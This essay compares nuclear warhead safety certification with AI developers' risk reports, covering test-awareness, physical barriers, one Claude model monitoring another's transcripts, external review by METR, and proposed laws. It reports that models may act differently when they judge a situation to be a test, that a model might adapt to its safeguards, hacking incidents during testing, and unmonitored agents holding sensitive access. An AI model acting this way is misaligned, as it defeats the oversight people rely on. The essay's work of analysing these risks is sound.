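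A model that treats a situation as an exercise may be more careful because someone is probably checking, but it may also be less careful because nothing in an exercise is real. In the four incidents that Anthropic described in September, its testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Developers therefore can't assume that test results are always too flattering, which makes the results harder to correct.

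### Duds and accidents

Most of the yearly work on warheads concerns whether they would explode as intended. A warhead that wouldn't is a dud, and a planner can assign another one to the target. The AI equivalent is a model that gives a poor answer or doesn't finish its task, and customers discover such failures all the time. Anthropic's risk report instead covers harmful actions that nobody ordered, which are more like an accidental nuclear detonation.

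This changes which parts of the warhead experience are relevant. Weapons engineers used the ratio of margin to uncertainty mainly to show that a warhead would work. To guard against accidents, they rely mainly on a few physical barriers designed into the warhead, such as the strong and weak links, which they can examine one at a time.

OpenAI's decision to train models without live internet access is a barrier of this kind. People can check whether a cable or network connection exists without understanding the model's reasoning. But most of the uses that make AI valuable require removing the barrier. A warhead stays disconnected almost all the time, whereas a model used for office work or research has to read, write and act on other systems every day.

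The warhead standard also assumes that an accident begins outside the weapon, with a crash, a fire or a stray current, none of which adapts to the safety devices. Anthropic gives so much attention to covert capabilities because a misaligned model might adapt to the safeguards against it.

Weapons designers also try to make their safety devices independent, so that one cause cannot defeat two of them. Independence is harder to achieve when one AI model checks another. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged out of 481 million. There may be no other practical way to read so much text, but a flaw shared by the Claude models could affect both the behavior in the transcripts and the review.

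No AI developer has committed to a figure like one in a million, and readers could take Anthropic's "low" to mean very different probabilities. The weapons laboratories could not prove by trials that they met their figure either, but because they had one, they had to admit where they fell short, as with the 30 safety exceptions that GAO counted.

### Who signs and who can object

The institutions differ at least as much as the technology:

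| | US warheads | Anthropic's risk reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the judgment | Each laboratory director, personally and by law | The company |
| Who could punish an unwelcome finding | Nobody lawfully, though a contractor employs the director | The company, which employs the staff and grants reviewers their access |
| Who can repeat the analysis | The rival design laboratory, with all the test data | Nobody outside in full, though AISI and METR can run their own tests |
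| Who reads it | The President, Congress and other cleared officials, without changes | Anyone, apart from redacted passages |

A director's signed letter puts one expert's reputation behind a judgment that superiors cannot edit, whereas Anthropic publishes its assessment as a company. Anthropic has an internal team similar to a red team. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot report, Samuel Bowman said that this team had the same information as the report's authors and disagreed with some of their framing, but agreed with their conclusion. Anthropic published the team's critique with the pilot report. It was more open in this respect than the warhead program, where even the President sees only a director's summary of a red team's findings.

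The weapons laboratories can benefit from finding problems, since a doubt about a warhead may bring money for research or a replacement. An AI company has much stronger reasons to be reassuring, because it needs to release models to pay for its computers. Anthropic has also filed to sell shares to the public. NNSA tried to keep advocacy out of the laboratories' technical reports, but Anthropic's February risk report included a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, and concluded that the company's work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Readers can separate the risk assessment from the case for the company, but putting them in different documents would make this easier.

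Some evidence suggests that this pressure affects what the company says. It told Congress in a letter that the hacking incidents resulted mainly from the configuration error and did not show that its models had misaligned goals, then backed away from that claim, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better. However, the company also raised its own risk rating in August and disclosed failures that outsiders would have struggled to find. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that these included a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

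California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk and prohibits retaliation against employees who report such risks. The protection for employees goes further than the warhead law, which protects the directors but does not mention the staff who supply their information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company's assessments meet the California act and the European Union's AI Act.

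Livermore's reviewers can repeat the work on a Los Alamos warhead because they can use its complete test record and do their own calculations. METR's October review instead relied on Anthropic's account. Gyges argues that METR is not a real check because it has too few staff, it has close social ties to the companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges the social ties and shares a building with some AI company staff.

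The complaint about authority is hard to answer. Even METR's more ambitious study of four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), let a company drop out silently and left out some unflattering claims. But Gyges goes too far in saying METR cannot be a meaningful check. METR's reviewers publicly called Anthropic's case far from adequate while the company still held a veto, and captured reviewers would probably have been kinder. The staff of the two weapons laboratories also know each other well and depend on the same agency for money.

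Amodei has promised to give METR or a similar group ongoing, employee-like access inside Anthropic. This would improve the evidence but would not give the evaluators power to stop anything. Mowshowitz reports that a trust with a role in Anthropic's governance could already request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so.

Only people with clearances can read the directors' letters, whereas anyone can read and criticize Anthropic's reports. Cotra argues persuasively that outsiders need to see the evidence itself, because developers and evaluators have no agreed methods and should not ask people to trust their judgment. Publishing the evidence could also help competitors learn which safeguards work and help the public tell which evaluators are good.

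Congress receives the complete warhead letters, but companies remove what they consider sensitive from AI reports before publishing them. They have legitimate reasons to hide details that would help an attacker, but the removals can also make the public safety case look stronger than the full one. METR found that some of the removed material made the monitoring look worse.

### A single state project

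In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government program to build advanced AI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. If such a program replaced the leading private companies, it would have a monopoly, as the nuclear weapons program does. But the government has kept two rival design laboratories within the nuclear weapons program since 1952, when it opened Livermore.

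Having a second laboratory has been useful. Livermore took part in reviewing the disputed W76, and the two laboratories calculated uncertainty differently, which revealed choices that a single laboratory might have treated as obvious.

Rivalry between the laboratories did not prevent every shared mistake. In the early 1960s, both misjudged how much radioactive decay would reduce the yield of their warheads. Two AI teams that trained similar models on similar data could easily miss the same problem too.

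If there were only one AI project, most of the people skilled enough to find a subtle mistake would be the ones who had made it. The warhead red teams that GAO studied had no money for experiments, and an AI reviewer without large computers would be similarly limited. A state project would probably also classify its risk reports, so the country would lose outside critics as well as rival developers.

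Competition among today's AI companies provides only a limited check. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's released models and published the results. This was a useful start, but neither company could examine the other's training or unreleased models. Cotra says competitors find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information in private. A government that owned two AI laboratories could order each to open its records to the other. But the government would have to pay for two sets of researchers and computers and protect two sets of secrets, and the arrangement might encourage the teams to race each other.

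The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside private AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A company could not dismiss those evaluators for an unwelcome finding, which would address Gyges's main objection to METR. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and Anthropic would publish at least three more risk reports in that time if it kept to its present schedule.

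OpenAI supports outside assessment in principle. It has backed mandatory national safety requirements and two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. But it may not welcome government staff with the power to delay its models.

Government evaluators would have access and some independence from the company, but not necessarily the skill or equipment to repeat its work. They would be more like NNSA officials, who comment on the laboratories' drafts, than like Livermore's reviewers. If the only AI project were run by the state, the evaluators would also work for the same government as the developers and lose much of the independence that makes them useful in a private company. Dual validation of warheads is a precedent for giving a second team its own data and experiments, though Congress left it optional.
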